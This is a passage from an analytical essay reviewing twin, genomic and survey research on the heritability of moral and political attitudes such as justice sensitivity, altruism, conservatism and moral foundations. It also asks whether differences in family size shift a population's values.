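These heritabilities range from 20 to 40 percent, and three of the four values for the shared environment are negative. Eftedal and colleagues' headline estimates are higher. They put the heritability of "principled" justice sensitivity, which makes people react more strongly to injustice whatever their role in it, at 45 percent. They put the heritability of "opportunistic" sensitivity, which makes people quick to notice wrongs against themselves and slow to notice wrongs they commit, at 69 percent.

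The estimates differ because principled and opportunistic sensitivity are latent factors, or dispositions inferred from what several answers have in common. A careless answer to one question affects only that question, so most such errors are left out of the factor and do not lower its estimated heritability. But the factors explained only about 40 percent of the variation in answers to the average question. The 69 percent figure is the heritability of an inferred disposition, and it overstates the heritability of people's actual answers.

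Principled sensitivity had almost no correlation with how often people said they had helped others, such as by donating blood or money. Moral opportunism was more closely related to partiality toward one's own country. In this sample, the genetic differences associated with opportunism also tended to be associated with opposition to immigration and foreign aid (a genetic correlation of 0.60) and with lower altruism (−0.46).

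*Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems* (Kleppesto, Czajkowski and colleagues, 2024) covers altruism in the same cohort, so its results are not fully independent of those on justice. Using data from 708 complete pairs and some twins without their co-twin, it estimates the heritability of self-reported altruism at 32 percent (confidence interval 11 to 46 percent). The shared environment accounted for 8 percent of the variation, which was not distinguishable from zero. Trust in other people had a heritability of 25 percent.

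Their altruism scale had only five items, on specific acts such as giving money to a stranger or pushing a stranger's car out of the snow. Its Cronbach's alpha, which estimates how consistently the items measure one thing, was 0.42, while researchers usually hope for at least 0.7. The low alpha suggests that the heritability of altruism might be higher than 32 percent. It is hard to know how much higher, since a generous person may never have had the chance to do some of these things.

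### Politics and authority

Twin researchers have studied political attitudes for longer. According to *Genes, Culture and Conservatism*, the Virginia 30,000 study of twins and their relatives put the heritability of conservatism at 65 percent for men and 45 percent for women. The Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart estimated it at 56 percent. Studying twins raised apart deals with upbringing more directly. If identical twins grow up in unrelated homes, a shared home can't explain their resemblance, and their correlation is itself an estimate of heritability.

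Heritability depends heavily on age. A study of twins from about 9 to 75 years old found no sign of genetic influence on conservatism before the age of 20. After that, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins. People may express more of their own dispositions once they leave home and choose their own company. A parent who judged by a fifteen-year-old's opinions could easily overestimate how firmly the child held the family's values.

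Upbringing seems to have a more lasting effect on authoritarianism, the preference for a traditional society with strong authority, than on social dominance orientation, the preference for some groups to stand above others. In a sample with an average age of 65, Kleppesto and colleagues attributed 32 percent of the variation in authoritarianism to genes and 30 percent to the shared environment. For social dominance orientation, the figures were 30 percent and 2 percent. The effect of upbringing on authoritarianism appeared mainly among women, a sex difference that the researchers say needs replication.

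A newer study that included twins' families, *Family environments shape authoritarian traits differently than dominance preferences* (Petrova, 2026), found the same contrast. It reports that upbringing strongly shaped authoritarian traits, while preferences for hierarchy depended on individual experiences outside the home. The study used short questionnaires, and its models assumed that genetic and environmental variation stayed the same across generations, which Petrova notes may not hold when cultural norms are changing.

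Given these results, Charles Galton Darwin's assumption that most children adopt their parents' creed may hold better for some creeds than for others. Parents may be able to teach obedience to tradition in a way that lasts for fifty years. The Australian results give much less reason to think that parents can have a lasting influence, other than through their genes, on whether their children care equally about strangers.

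### The dispute over moral foundations

The evidence is less consistent for moral foundations theory, which holds that people base moral judgments on at least five concerns: harm, fairness, loyalty to the group, respect for authority, and purity. Its proponents call the first two "individualising" and the other three "binding". An ethics of equal concern requires people to place much less weight on group loyalty, so the heritability of the binding concerns is relevant to how many people might resist it.

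Kevin Smith, John Alford and colleagues tested moral foundations theory on Australian twins in *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations* (2017). They found little evidence that moral foundations were heritable. People's scores also changed considerably between two surveys about two years apart, which would be unexpected if moral foundations were stable dispositions.

Jonathan Haidt, one of the theory's founders, reviewed an earlier version of the paper and later published the review. His main complaint in *Are moral foundations heritable?* is that the first survey measured each foundation with only two questions. He and his colleagues had since discarded three of the ten questions, which were among the worst of the forty they had originally tried. In data from 28,596 other people, the average alpha was 0.74 for the full questionnaire, 0.71 for the twenty-item version, and 0.53 for the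 ten items in the first twin survey.

Smith and colleagues defended their short measure by showing that its scores correlated at between 0.73 and 0.88 with those from the twenty-item version, but the longer version contained the same items. Haidt generated four columns of random digits and found that the average of the first two correlated at 0.74 with the average of all four. Shared items alone can therefore produce a correlation close to those in the twin data. Haidt's objection to the defence of the short measure is convincing, but it has less force against the second survey, which used the twenty-item version.

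In *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?*, Smith and Hatemi (2020) reanalysed the data in a way meant to favour moral foundations theory. They ignored the theory's division into five foundations, ignored sex differences, and removed every item on which fraternal twins were at least as alike as identical twins, which guaranteed that they would find some heritability. They still found no more than 12 to 14 percent with the ten items and 23 to 24 percent with the twenty. Models with no genetic influence fitted the data just as well.

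Poor measurement can explain some of this. Random error in effect multiplies both twin correlations, and therefore the heritability estimate, by the reliability of the scale. Dividing by the reliability corrects for this, raising 14 percent to about 26 percent (with a reliability of 0.53) and 24 percent to about 34 percent (with a reliability of 0.71). Both corrections are probably too large, because a score based on all the items should be more reliable than one based on two or four. Haidt was right that the first survey could not show that moral foundations lack heritability, but the corrected figures are still well below most of those for political conservatism.

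Zakharin and Bates (2022) found stronger support for heritability in two twin studies with a combined sample of 2,020. They estimated a heritability of 49 percent for the individualising concerns and 66 percent for the binding ones. These estimates are for latent factors, like those in the study of justice sensitivity, so they should be higher than estimates based on plain scores. The evidence that individual foundations had their own genetic influences was less consistent. Zakharin and Bates say that the distinction between authority and loyalty might be purely learned, or that their short questionnaires might not have been able to detect the difference.

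They also found a heritability of 40 percent for a general factor that raised people's scores on every foundation. This factor might reflect overall moral concern or a habit of giving high ratings. Haidt had noticed that some people rate almost every consideration as relevant to their moral judgments. *Remapping the foundations of morality* (Zakharin and Bates, 2021), an earlier study of 11,496 people, described a similar factor as "general/acquiescence". It found that no existing model of the questionnaire fitted the answers well, and replaced the five foundations with seven. For example, it split loyalty into loyalty to one's clan and loyalty to one's country. Some of the disagreement over heritability may therefore come from measuring several attitudes as if they were one.

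Smith and Hatemi found "consistent and significant evidence of heritability" when they gave twins moral dilemmas instead of the foundations questionnaire. However, they acknowledge earlier work by Kahane and colleagues showing that answers to sacrificial dilemmas have little to do with other utilitarian beliefs. Their twin result fits Bates's finding on instrumental harm, but it adds little to the case that equal concern for strangers is heritable, because someone can be willing to push a man off a footbridge without caring about anyone far away.

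### What could make the estimates wrong

All the estimates from twins raised together assume that the environmental influences on a trait are no more similar for identical twins than for fraternal twins. This "equal environments assumption" is doubtful for attitudes, because identical twins may spend more time together, share more friends, and talk each other into the same opinions. The formulas would count that extra resemblance as genetic.

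In an example from another field, a study of 44,500 American twin pairs attributed nearly a third of the variation in earnings to genes, but same-sex twins tend to work at the same companies, which may have inflated the estimate (Dolan, 2026, *Genes may explain about a third of earnings differences*). In *It's Time to Abandon the Classical Twin Method*, the psychologist Jay Joseph (2026) argues that the method's assumptions are so weak that researchers should stop using it to study the genetics of behaviour.

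Defenders of the method answer that people may treat identical twins alike because the twins behave alike, which would make the similar treatment partly an effect of their genes. That is plausible for some traits, but it also means that "genetic" has a broad meaning in these studies. Eftedal and colleagues point out that if genes lead people to seek out certain experiences, a twin study counts the effects of those experiences as genetic. For example, a child who is sociable partly because of her genes might join a charitable group to be with her friends and learn concern for strangers from its members. A twin study would count this effect of the group towards the heritability of concern for strangers.

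The study of twins reared apart found a heritability of 56 percent for conservatism. Because these twins grew up in different homes, the result gives some reason to think that Joseph's conclusion is too strong. But twins reared apart are rare, and similar evidence on impartial beneficence would be more relevant.

Other problems bias the estimates in different directions. The table shows what the formulas would produce if the true shares were 40 percent for genes and 10 percent for the shared environment, but one assumption failed.

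| Problem | rMZ | rDZ | Estimated h² | Estimated c² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.30 | 40% | 10% |
| More similar treatment adds 0.05 to the identical twins' correlation | 0.55 | 0.30 | 50% | 5% |
| Parents resemble each other, so fraternal twins share 60% of the relevant variants | 0.50 | 0.34 | 32% | 18% |
| The questionnaire has a reliability of 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 28% | 7% |
| Half of the genetic share comes from dominance | 0.50 | 0.25 | 50% | 0% |

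The third row shows assortative mating, the tendency of people to have children with partners who resemble them. Couples often share religious and political views. If they also share some of the genetic variants associated with those views, their fraternal twins will share more than the usual half of those variants. The twins' extra resemblance then looks like an effect of upbringing, so the heritability estimate is too low.

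Random measurement error lowers the estimated effects of both genes and the shared environment. A habit of agreeing with whatever a questionnaire proposes can raise the genetic estimate if that habit is heritable.

Dominance, in the last row, means that the effect of one copy of a gene depends on the other copy. Parents pass on single copies, not pairs, so children do not reliably inherit such effects. In the example, additive effects, which make children resemble their parents, account for only 20 percent of the variation, yet the formula gives 50 percent. Dominance would produce correlations for fraternal twins that are less than half those for identical twins, as in three rows of the justice data, but chance could produce them too.

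A narrow sample can raise or lower heritability. Genes account for a larger share of the differences between people if they all grew up in similar circumstances, and a smaller share if they vary little genetically. Kleppesto and colleagues describe their Norwegian twins as culturally homogeneous, with a fairly narrow range of incomes and social positions. Bates's twins were all Australian. We can't infer from these studies how heritable impartial concern is in Ethiopia or China, where Cappelen and colleagues found very different average levels of it.

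### Evidence from DNA

Geneticists can also estimate heritability without twins. They measure many single nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), places in the genome where people commonly differ by a single DNA letter, and estimate how much of the variation in a trait is associated with these differences. The result, called SNP heritability, is usually lower than a twin estimate, partly because the method misses many rare variants.

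*The genetic architecture of economic and political preferences* (2012) reported that SNP estimates of heritability for political and economic attitudes were about half of those from twin and family studies. *Personality Genomics* gives lower figures for personality traits, ranging from about 5 to 15 percent with a median of about 10 percent. *Exploring the Genetic Etiology of Trust in Adolescents* reported an SNP estimate of 7 percent for general trust, about a fifth of the twin estimate for additive effects. The standard error was 17 percentage points, so the true figure could be zero or as high as the twin estimate.

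The gap between twin and SNP estimates of heritability depends on the trait. *Childhood behaviour problems show the greatest gap between DNA-based and twin heritability* found SNP heritabilities of about 25 percent for cognitive abilities, half the twin figure. For children's self-reported behaviour problems, the twin estimate averaged 37 percent and the SNP estimate only 5 percent. SNP estimates miss rare variants, but that would not obviously explain why the gap is so much wider for behaviour than for cognitive ability. Dominance or unequal environments might explain some of the difference. Studies of moral attitudes also rely on self-report questionnaires, so the behaviour results are a reason for caution about the higher twin estimates.

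SNP estimates can also be too high. Parents who pass on a variant usually raise the child too, and the variant may be correlated with some feature of the home they provide. Comparing siblings avoids this problem because each child inherits one of a parent's two copies at random. *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations* describes how within-family studies use this natural experiment to isolate direct genetic effects, which are the effects of people's own variants on themselves.

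The correction can be large. Researchers often combine many SNPs into a polygenic score, which predicts a trait from a person's DNA. *Polygenic prediction of occupational status GWAS elucidates genetic and environmental interplay* found that predictions of occupational status were 54 to 57 percent weaker within families than across the population. The paper attributed the drop roughly equally to the effects of parents and to assortative mating. Parents influence moral attitudes as well as occupational status, and people consider both when choosing partners.

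Within-family studies have addressed political attitudes only indirectly. PsyPost's *Genetic variations help explain the link between cognitive ability and liberalism* reports that siblings with higher polygenic scores for intelligence and education tend to be more liberal than their brothers and sisters. Edwards, one of the researchers, warns that some of the variants in these scores may not influence intelligence. Ahlskog's study of Swedish twins used a similar score for cognitive performance and twelve questions on taxes, welfare and regulation. PsyPost's *How childhood class alters the genetic pathways of political ideology* reports that the way genes influenced economic views varied with the class in which people grew up.

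Neither study estimates the total heritability of political views. But they suggest that genes can affect an attitude through traits with no particular moral content, and that the same variants may favour different opinions in different surroundings.

Genomic research on impartial concern itself would be more useful. If the two methods' estimates differed by the same ratio as they do for political preferences, Bates's 58 percent would correspond to a SNP heritability of about 29 percent. If impartial beneficence were more like a typical personality trait, the figure would be nearer 10 percent. The difference matters to the argument that an impartial ethics will die out, because differences in family size can change a population genetically only through the effects that parents reliably pass on.

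## Does heritability limit how far moral attitudes can change?

Heritability describes how people differ from one another, and the average can rise or fall without affecting it. So even if Bates's twin estimate is right, and genetic differences account for 58 percent of the variation in impartial beneficence, teaching, laws and good examples could still change the average level. The remaining 42 percent is not a limit on how much they can change it.

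### Averages and differences

Four hypothetical people score 25, 35, 45 and 55 on a test of concern for strangers, for an average of 40. Two have genes that lower their scores by 10 points, and two have genes that raise them by 10. Within each pair, one person's upbringing lowers their score by 5 points and the other's raises it by 5. The genetic differences have a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 100, and the differences in upbringing have a variance of 25. Heritability is therefore 100/125, or 80 percent.

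Now a new school subject raises every score by 20 points, to 45, 55, 65 and 75. Everyone is as far from the average as before, so heritability is still 80 percent. But the least concerned person now scores above the old average.

Average height has also changed while its heritability stayed nearly the same. Jelenkovic, Hur and colleagues (2016), in *Genetic and environmental influences on adult human height across birth cohorts*, pooled data on 143,390 twin pairs. Men born before 1910 were 171.6 cm tall on average, and men born in the 1970s were 179.9 cm tall. The heritability of height was 78 percent in the earlier group and 77 percent in the later one. The mix of countries changed between the two periods, but the average also rose by about 9 cm when only European men were counted. The likely cause is better living standards, including better food and less childhood disease.

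High heritability is evidence about the effects of the environment, but only within the range of environments that people in the study had experienced. Among the men born before 1910, influences other than genes accounted for 22 percent of the variation in height, equivalent to a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of about 3 cm. Average height then rose by almost three times that much. A twin study of the older men would have suggested that diet mattered little, because hardly any of them had eaten as well as their grandsons would.

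Bates's result has the same limitation. It suggests that the differences between these Australian twins' homes did little to make some twins more impartial than others. But if few of the twins grew up with schools and neighbours that all treated equal concern for strangers as a basic duty, we can't infer from it how such an upbringing would affect children.

Low heritability doesn't show that a trait is easy to change, either. Nearly everyone is born with ten fingers, and many people with fewer than ten lost the others in accidents. So finger number has low heritability, even though genes guide the growth of every hand. *Genes, culture, and scientific racism* points out that dividing up the variation in a trait gives no insight into how the trait develops.

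Wilson claims that genes hold culture on a leash. If they do, the leash consists mostly of predispositions that humans share, such as a readiness to put one's own children first. Twin studies examine differences between people, so they can't measure these shared predispositions. Whether the heritability of impartial concern is zero or 80 percent, the leash could be very short or very long.

### How culture changes heritability

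Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna (2022), in *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability*, argue that a trait has no single heritability, because the figure depends on what people have learned from one another. Their main illustration is skin cancer. In a sunny country without sunscreen, genes for pale skin greatly raise the risk. Once everyone wears sunscreen and a hat, the habit "masks" these genetic differences by reducing their effect, so the heritability of skin cancer should fall. Tanning salons would unmask the differences, because tanning is most dangerous for people who burn easily. Uchiyama and colleagues know of no study that has tested these predictions.

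A new practice also affects heritability as it spreads. While only some people have adopted it, it adds to the non-genetic differences between people, so heritability tends to fall. Once everyone has adopted it, those added differences disappear and heritability tends to recover, unless the practice itself masks or unmasks genetic differences. The table applies this to the school subject in the earlier example.

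| Situation | Average score | Genetic variance | Other variance | Heritability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new subject | 40 | 100 | 25 | 80% |
| A random half of pupils take it and gain 20 points | 50 | 100 | 125 | 44% |
| Everyone takes it and gains 20 points | 60 | 100 | 25 | 80% |
| Everyone takes it, and it helps the less inclined more (25 points against 15) | 60 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| Everyone takes it, and it helps the more inclined more (30 points against 10) | 60 | 400 | 25 | 94% |

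In the last three rows, the subject is equally effective on average, but heritability ranges from 50 to 94 percent. The heritability of impartial concern might well be higher in a country whose schools very successfully taught every child equal concern than in one that left this to parents.

In a real example from twin data that Uchiyama and colleagues cite, the heritability of reading and spelling scores was 84 percent among Australian kindergarten children but only 33 percent among Swedish and Norwegian ones. A year later, it was 80 percent in Australia and 79 percent in Scandinavia. Australian kindergartens taught every child to read, but Scandinavian ones didn't, so scores there depended heavily on how much parents had taught their children at home, until school gave everyone similar lessons.

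Another of their examples supports Charles Galton Darwin's argument about birth control. The heritability of family size in the United States rose considerably in the mid-twentieth century, probably because people had a wider range of acceptable choices. An inherited wish for a large family has little effect where custom dictates how many children a couple has, but more where couples can choose. Cultural change can therefore strengthen genetic selection as well as weaken it.

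Most twin research covers a narrow range of cultures. A review of studies published between 1958 and 2012 found that 94 percent of the twin pairs came from Western populations, and most of the rest from China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Heritability estimates for moral attitudes might be quite different in a country where one religion teaches everyone the same duties to strangers, or where neighbouring villages teach opposite duties.

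### Education in Norway

The best-known measured change in heritability is in how long people stay in education. Heath, Berg and colleagues (1985), in *Education policy and the heritability of educational attainment*, studied Norwegian twins and their parents. Among people born before 1940, genes accounted for 41 percent of the variation and family background for 47 percent. For men born between 1940 and 1960, the genetic share rose to between 67 and 74 percent and the family share fell to between 8 and 10 percent, while for women the shares hardly changed.

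Genes can't have changed that much in so short a time. Jon Martin Sundet, who co-authored the study, explained the shift in a later article, *Looking at the Nature paper in the rearview mirror* (2016). Before the war, only children whose families could pay for it got an education beyond elementary school. Afterwards the government offered cheap loans, so schooling depended less on parents' money and more on the pupils themselves. Women benefited less because many people still thought education was wasted on a future housewife. Sundet adds that a later study of Norwegians born since 1967 found the reverse, with a heritability of 40 percent for men and 55 percent for women.

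The exact figures depend on the method. The heritability estimate for the pre-war group drops from 41 percent to about 23 percent when the analysis uses only the twins' data and not their parents'. But a Spanish study, *Equality in Educational Policy and the Heritability of Educational Attainment*, reports a similar change, with heritability among men rising from 44 to 67 percent after a school reform in 1970. The genetic variance stayed about the same while the variance due to the home shrank, so genetic differences made up a larger share of a smaller total.

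Equal opportunity does not necessarily raise heritability. *Genetic and environmental variation in educational attainment* (2020) pooled data on 193,518 twins from 16 countries and found that heritability was higher among those born before 1950 than among younger people. Sundet also mentions evidence that heritability fell in the United States, and suggests that university fees and growing inequality may have caused the fall.

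### Objections to the cultural account

These mixed results support one of the commentaries on the article by Uchiyama and colleagues. *Changes in heritability* (2022) argues that predicting how heritability will respond to changes in a population is probably impossible and would have little value. The table above shows part of the difficulty. To predict the heritability of concern for strangers after a school reform, we would need to know in advance which children the reform would help most. Burt (2022) objects that the model is underdeveloped, neglects social structure, and overemphasizes heritability estimates.

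The three researchers replied that some of the disagreement came from misconceptions about heritability and culture, and they still thought the two fields should work together. The objections weaken their predictions, such as the claim that culturally uniform societies will tend to have higher heritabilities. But the objections do not support treating heritability as a limit on moral change, because a figure that changes unpredictably would be a poor measure of how far an attitude can move. Byrne and Olson (2023) want behaviour geneticists to say in their research reports that heritability depends on context, because they regard the belief that heritable traits can't change as false and socially dangerous.

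Sunscreen and vitamin pills are easy cases because each deals with a single well-understood cause. But schizophrenia and depression involve many genetic differences, and nobody has found anything that masks them nearly as well. Heritable traits may be hard to change, and we have to find out by looking at what has changed them. Moral attitudes seem easier to change, like height. American opposition to same-sex marriage fell much too fast for genetic change to explain. But agreeing that other people may marry requires no sacrifice from most people, so this is weaker evidence that a population could come to give strangers' children the same weight as its own.

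Waring, Wood and Xue (2021) propose in *Culture is Reducing Genetic Heritability and Superseding Genetic Adaptation* that cultural adaptation is taking over from genetic adaptation in the long run. They present this as a hypothesis still to be tested. If it is true, the genetic version of the argument against demanding ethics will matter less over time, but the cultural version might matter more, because a norm can also lose followers when people copy their more successful neighbours.

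### Temperament and doctrine

A person might inherit a tendency to feel distress at the suffering of people far away, but nobody inherits a belief in utilitarianism itself. The tendency would make some doctrines more attractive than others, and which doctrines are available depends on where and when the person lives. The same tendency might lead someone to nurse lepers in a medieval convent, become a missionary in the nineteenth century, or give away a tenth of their salary today.

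There is good evidence that one disposition can support opposite views in different countries. McFarland, Ageyev and Abalakina-Paap (1992), in *Authoritarianism in the Former Soviet Union*, surveyed 163 people in Moscow about two months before the attempted coup of August 1991, and 279 adults in Kentucky and New Mexico that September. They used nearly the same authoritarianism scale in both countries, but in the Russian version they replaced a reference to the Bible, for example, with one to Marxism-Leninism. People who scored high on authoritarianism supported the norms they had grown up with. In Moscow, they tended to favour equality and oppose laissez-faire individualism, while in the American sample they tended to do the opposite.

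The connection to a doctrine can also weaken. In 1989, agreement with the five Soviet items correlated at 0.69 with the rest of the scale. By mid-1991, when few people still championed the official ideology, the correlation was 0.45. But the connection may take a long time to disappear. Krauss found that authoritarianism was still associated with support for communism in Romania more than ten years after the regime fell, and suggested that the link might extend to future generations.

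McFarland and colleagues did not study twins, so their results can't show that the disposition was inherited. The Norwegian estimates suggest that authoritarianism is partly heritable, but that upbringing affects it about as much. The American sample was haphazard, since psychology students chose whom to interview, but a difference in sampling seems unlikely to explain why the relationship between authoritarianism and equality was reversed.

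Both temperament and culture influence moral attitudes. *Do needs for security and certainty predict cultural and economic conservatism?* (2014) found, using data from 51 nations, that people who value conformity, security and tradition more than independence and novelty reliably held more conservative views on cultural issues. This relationship was stronger in some countries than in others. On economic issues, these people leaned left on average, but less so if they were politically engaged.

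Malka and Soto (2015) explain the economic result by two influences that can have opposite effects. People who want security may like a welfare state because it protects them. But where politicians and commentators present free markets and traditional values as a package, these people may accept the free markets along with the values, especially if they follow politics closely.

Impartial concern could work in a similar way, though this extrapolates from research on other dispositions. A temperament that makes people care about distant strangers would make some doctrines much easier to accept, but wouldn't determine which one a person adopts. An ethics of equal concern could therefore lose its followers to a rival doctrine even if the temperament stayed just as common. It could also survive a decline in the temperament if it attracted people who joined for company or status, or because they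 found its arguments convincing.

### What selection could act on

If impartial concern is partly heritable, some people are by nature drawn to an ethics that most people find unnatural. This gives the ethics a lasting source of followers, including people whose parents don't follow it. Many genetic variants probably contribute, each with a small effect, so two parents with ordinary levels of impartial concern can have a child who inherits unusually many of the variants that increase it.

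By a rough calculation, about three-quarters of the people in the top 5 percent for impartial concern would have no parent in the top 5 percent. This assumes that the trait follows a bell curve and has a heritability of 58 percent, that genetic effects simply add up, that a shared home has no effect, and that people choose their partners without regard to the trait. If the trait did not run in families at all, the figure would be 90 percent. A movement for equal concern could therefore lose all its members' children and still find many natural recruits among other people's children.

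Natural selection can also act on the same variants. If people strongly inclined towards impartial concern have fewer children than others over many generations, the variants will become less common, and ordinary families will produce fewer such people. The loss would be slow at first, because people with average scores, who would never join a demanding movement, carry most copies of these variants. If differences in impartial concern had no genetic basis, a gap in family size could still affect how many children grew up hearing the doctrine, but it could not change how receptive people were by nature.

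Twin studies do not show whether such a gap in family size exists. If people who score high on impartial beneficence have as many children as everyone else, selection will not lower the average, whether heritability is 58 percent or even 100 percent.

The genetic version of the argument therefore requires both that moral attitudes are heritable and that people with different attitudes have different numbers of children. The cultural version, such as Charles Galton Darwin's prediction about religions that forbid contraception, doesn't require heritability.

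Whether people with a particular moral temperament have more or fewer children than others also depends on doctrine. A woman with a strong concern for strangers might have entered a convent in one century and had no children. In another century, a woman with the same temperament might have joined a church that ran a mission hospital and encouraged large families. Selection would act against the temperament in the first case and in favour of it in the second. It would make such people rare only if they kept having fewer children than others even as the doctrines that attracted them changed.

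## Do differences in family size shift a population's values?

In surveys, people with liberal attitudes to abortion, marriage and the role of women tend to have fewer children. In the United States, these differences in family size have shifted public opinion by a few percentage points in a generation. There is much less evidence about generosity.

### Family values in the United States

In *Differential fertility makes society more conservative on family values*, Vogl and Freese (2020) analysed answers that 12,017 adults aged 25 or older gave to the US General Social Survey between 2004 and 2018. Respondents were asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion for any reason, whether homosexual couples should have the right to marry, and how many siblings they had.

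Each additional sibling was associated with 2.6 percentage points more opposition to abortion and 2.3 points more opposition to same-sex marriage. People with many children of their own were also more conservative on both issues. The gap between childless people and parents of seven was between 28 and 40 points, depending on the issue.

To measure how much this affects the whole population, Vogl and Freese compared actual opinion with what it would be if every family counted once. A couple with four children contributes four times as many people to the next generation as a couple with one child. Dividing each person's weight by the number of children in the family they grew up in removes the larger family's extra weight.

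Suppose that five couples have one child each and another five have three each. Of the only children, 40 percent grow up to oppose abortion, compared with 60 percent of the others. There are 5 only children and 15 others, so 55 percent of the new generation is opposed. If every family counted once, the figure would be 50 percent. The difference of 5 points is what Vogl and Freese call the composition effect. In general, let ηₖ be the share of people who come from families with k children, and πₖ the share of those people who are opposed. The reweighted share is

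η̃ₖ = (ηₖ / k) / Σⱼ (ηⱼ / j)

and the composition effect is

Δ = Σₖ (ηₖ − η̃ₖ) πₖ

The table gives the results for all the survey years together.

| Issue | Opposed | Opposed if every family counted once | Composition effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 57% | 53% | 3.6 points |
| Same-sex marriage | 41% | 38% | 3.0 points |

Opposition to same-sex marriage fell from 58 to 25 percent over the same period. It fell about equally in families of every size, so the gap between large and small families persisted. Differences in family size therefore account for a growing share of the remaining opposition. In 2018, 54.8 million American adults opposed same-sex marriage, and Vogl and Freese calculate that the number would have been 46.9 million if family size and attitude were unrelated.

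Having many siblings probably doesn't make people conservative. Religious people and people with less education tend to have larger families and more conservative views. Adjusting for religiosity and education removed 82 to 87 percent of the link between number of siblings and opposition to abortion, and 70 to 75 percent of the link with opposition to same-sex marriage. If religious Americans started having families of ordinary size, much of the composition effect would presumably disappear.

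The pattern is also specific to family issues. Vogl and Freese checked 63 questions that the survey asked throughout the period. They found that views on taxes and spending, immigration and gun rights had weaker links to number of siblings, some of them in the opposite direction. This makes sense, because traditional family norms encourage people to have children, unlike views on gun rights. A norm of equal concern for strangers also has no direct connection with births, so the figures for abortion are a poor guide to what would happen to that norm.

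The method uses the grown-up children's own opinions, so it counts people who rejected their parents' views and doesn't have to assume that parents pass their views on. But it does assume that people would hold the same opinions if all families had been the same size, and parents of four might have raised two children differently. It also can't separate genes from upbringing. Vogl and Freese describe their result as selection on a "cultural phenotype" (a phenotype is an observable trait).

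### Gender equality around the world

Population growth has had a similar effect on global support for gender equality. In *Demographic processes constrain global growth in gender egalitarianism*, Akaliyski, Bowen and colleagues (2026) combined surveys from 78 countries that are home to more than 86 percent of the world's adults. They scored people from 0 to 100 on their views on whether women have an equal right to paid work, whether university matters as much for girls as for boys, and whether women make equally good political leaders.

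Between 1995 and 2022, the average country's score rose from 52.1 to 62.5, but the score of the average person in the world rose only from 52.7 to 55.2. Countries with less support for equality had faster-growing adult populations, so they made up a larger share of the world's adults by 2022. If each country had kept its 1995 share, the average person's score would have reached 57.0.

Population growth therefore lowered the final figure by 1.8 points. This is large compared with the actual rise of 2.5 points, but it explains less than a quarter of the difference between the average country and the average person. Most of that difference arose because attitudes changed less in some very populous countries.

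Akaliyski and colleagues also examined the number of children that women had by their forties, using data from 101 countries. They separated differences between countries from differences between women in the same country:

- **Between countries**, women had 0.62 fewer children for every 28 points (one standard deviation) by which their country's average score was higher.
- **Within countries**, women had 0.10 fewer children for every 28 points by which their own score was above their country's average.

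The result between countries is weak evidence about natural selection. Countries with more support for gender equality also tend to be richer, more educated and less religious. Adjusting for age, education, income, town size and religiosity reduced the difference from 0.62 to 0.21 children, which was no longer clearly distinguishable from zero. Support for gender equality in the average country also rose by 10 points in 27 years, much too fast for genetic change, so there is no reason to assume that differences between countries are genetic.

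The comparison within countries is closer to what selection requires, because it is between women in the same society. Women with less egalitarian views also started having children about a year and a half earlier, which shortens the time between generations and adds slightly to their numerical advantage. But the same adjustments reduced the difference in family size from 0.10 to 0.04 children. The surveys had no genetic data and did not follow the women's children, so Akaliyski and colleagues had to rely on other research to argue that parents pass on their views about gender. Twenty years of raising a family may also have partly shaped a woman's opinions at 45.

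### Left and right

Fieder and Huber (2024), in *Demography leads to more conservative European societies*, used two surveys with a total of about 187,000 participants. They found that right-wing people had more children and grandchildren than left-wing people in most of the countries they studied, and that the share of right-wing people increased from one generation to the next. Dolan (2024), in *Demographic differences in fertility linked to generational shifts in the political landscape*, reports that the increase was about 8 to 11 percentage points in Germany and France.

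An increase of that size would be remarkable, but it depends on how one assigns political views to the younger generations. Participants reported their own politics and how many children and grandchildren they had. Counting those descendants gives the share of people with right-wing parents or grandparents, and many of those descendants will not be right-wing themselves.

The difference in family size is also small. *Political Attitude and Fertility* (Fieder and Huber, 2018), an earlier analysis of European data, found that political orientation accounted for 0.05 percent of the variation in number of children, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.02. Education accounted for 1.5 percent.

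The link between political views and family size also varies by country and generation. Dolan reports that left-leaning people had more children than right-leaning people in Israel, and that the link was weak or inconsistent in Sweden. In the oldest generation, left-leaning people in many countries had more siblings than conservatives did, so left-leaning people may once have had more children.

The gap is recent in the United States as well. Dolan (2026), in *Left-leaning Americans are driving the U.S. birth decline, new study finds*, describes a later study in which Fieder and Huber analysed 22,975 Americans over the age of 40. Among those born early in the twentieth century, political orientation was almost unrelated to family size. The gap opened with people born between 1943 and 1947, who reached adulthood as modern contraceptives became available. After that, right-wing people continued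 to have about enough children to replace themselves, while left-wing people had far fewer. Charles Galton Darwin predicted roughly this pattern in 1953. However, the gap appeared mainly among White Americans, and the survey had no data on contraceptive use.

Fieder told Dolan that much of the rightward shift in many countries is related to demographic change. The evidence for this is weak. Americans became far more liberal about same-sex marriage while the gap in family size was widening, and Vogl and Freese found that fertility did not vary with support for the Republican Party. The social attitudes associated with larger families are more consistent across countries than party politics. Kara-Yakoubian (2026) reports that across 72 countries, people with conservative social attitudes tended to have more children, and that the link was stronger among women.

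### Do generous people have fewer children?

Most of the evidence suggests that generous people have more children than selfish people. In *Generosity pays*, Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues (2018) analysed four large data sets from Europe and the United States. They defined unselfishness as wanting to help others out of concern for their welfare, and measured it by people's attitudes and by how often they said they helped.

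Two of the data sets followed the same people over time. In Britain, people who gave more money to charity and volunteered more in 2010 went on to have more children by 2016 than selfish people did, according to Pacific Standard's *Altruists Make More Money and Have More Kids*. In a 14-year American survey, the most altruistic quarter had the most children. Following people over time makes it less likely that the link exists because having children made them more generous, but it doesn't rule out other explanations, such as religion.

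The researchers suggest that selfish people have fewer children because their worse relationships give them fewer opportunities, or because they are less willing to make the sacrifices that children require. One of the researchers, Brent Simpson, said in Stockholm University's *New study shows unselfish people have more children and earn more money* that it is debatable how unselfish having more children is.

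Results from other studies are less consistent. *Greed*, a later study, again found that people with more prosocial motivation had more children. But it found no significant link between number of children and social value orientation, a measure of self-interest based on how people divide resources between themselves and someone else.

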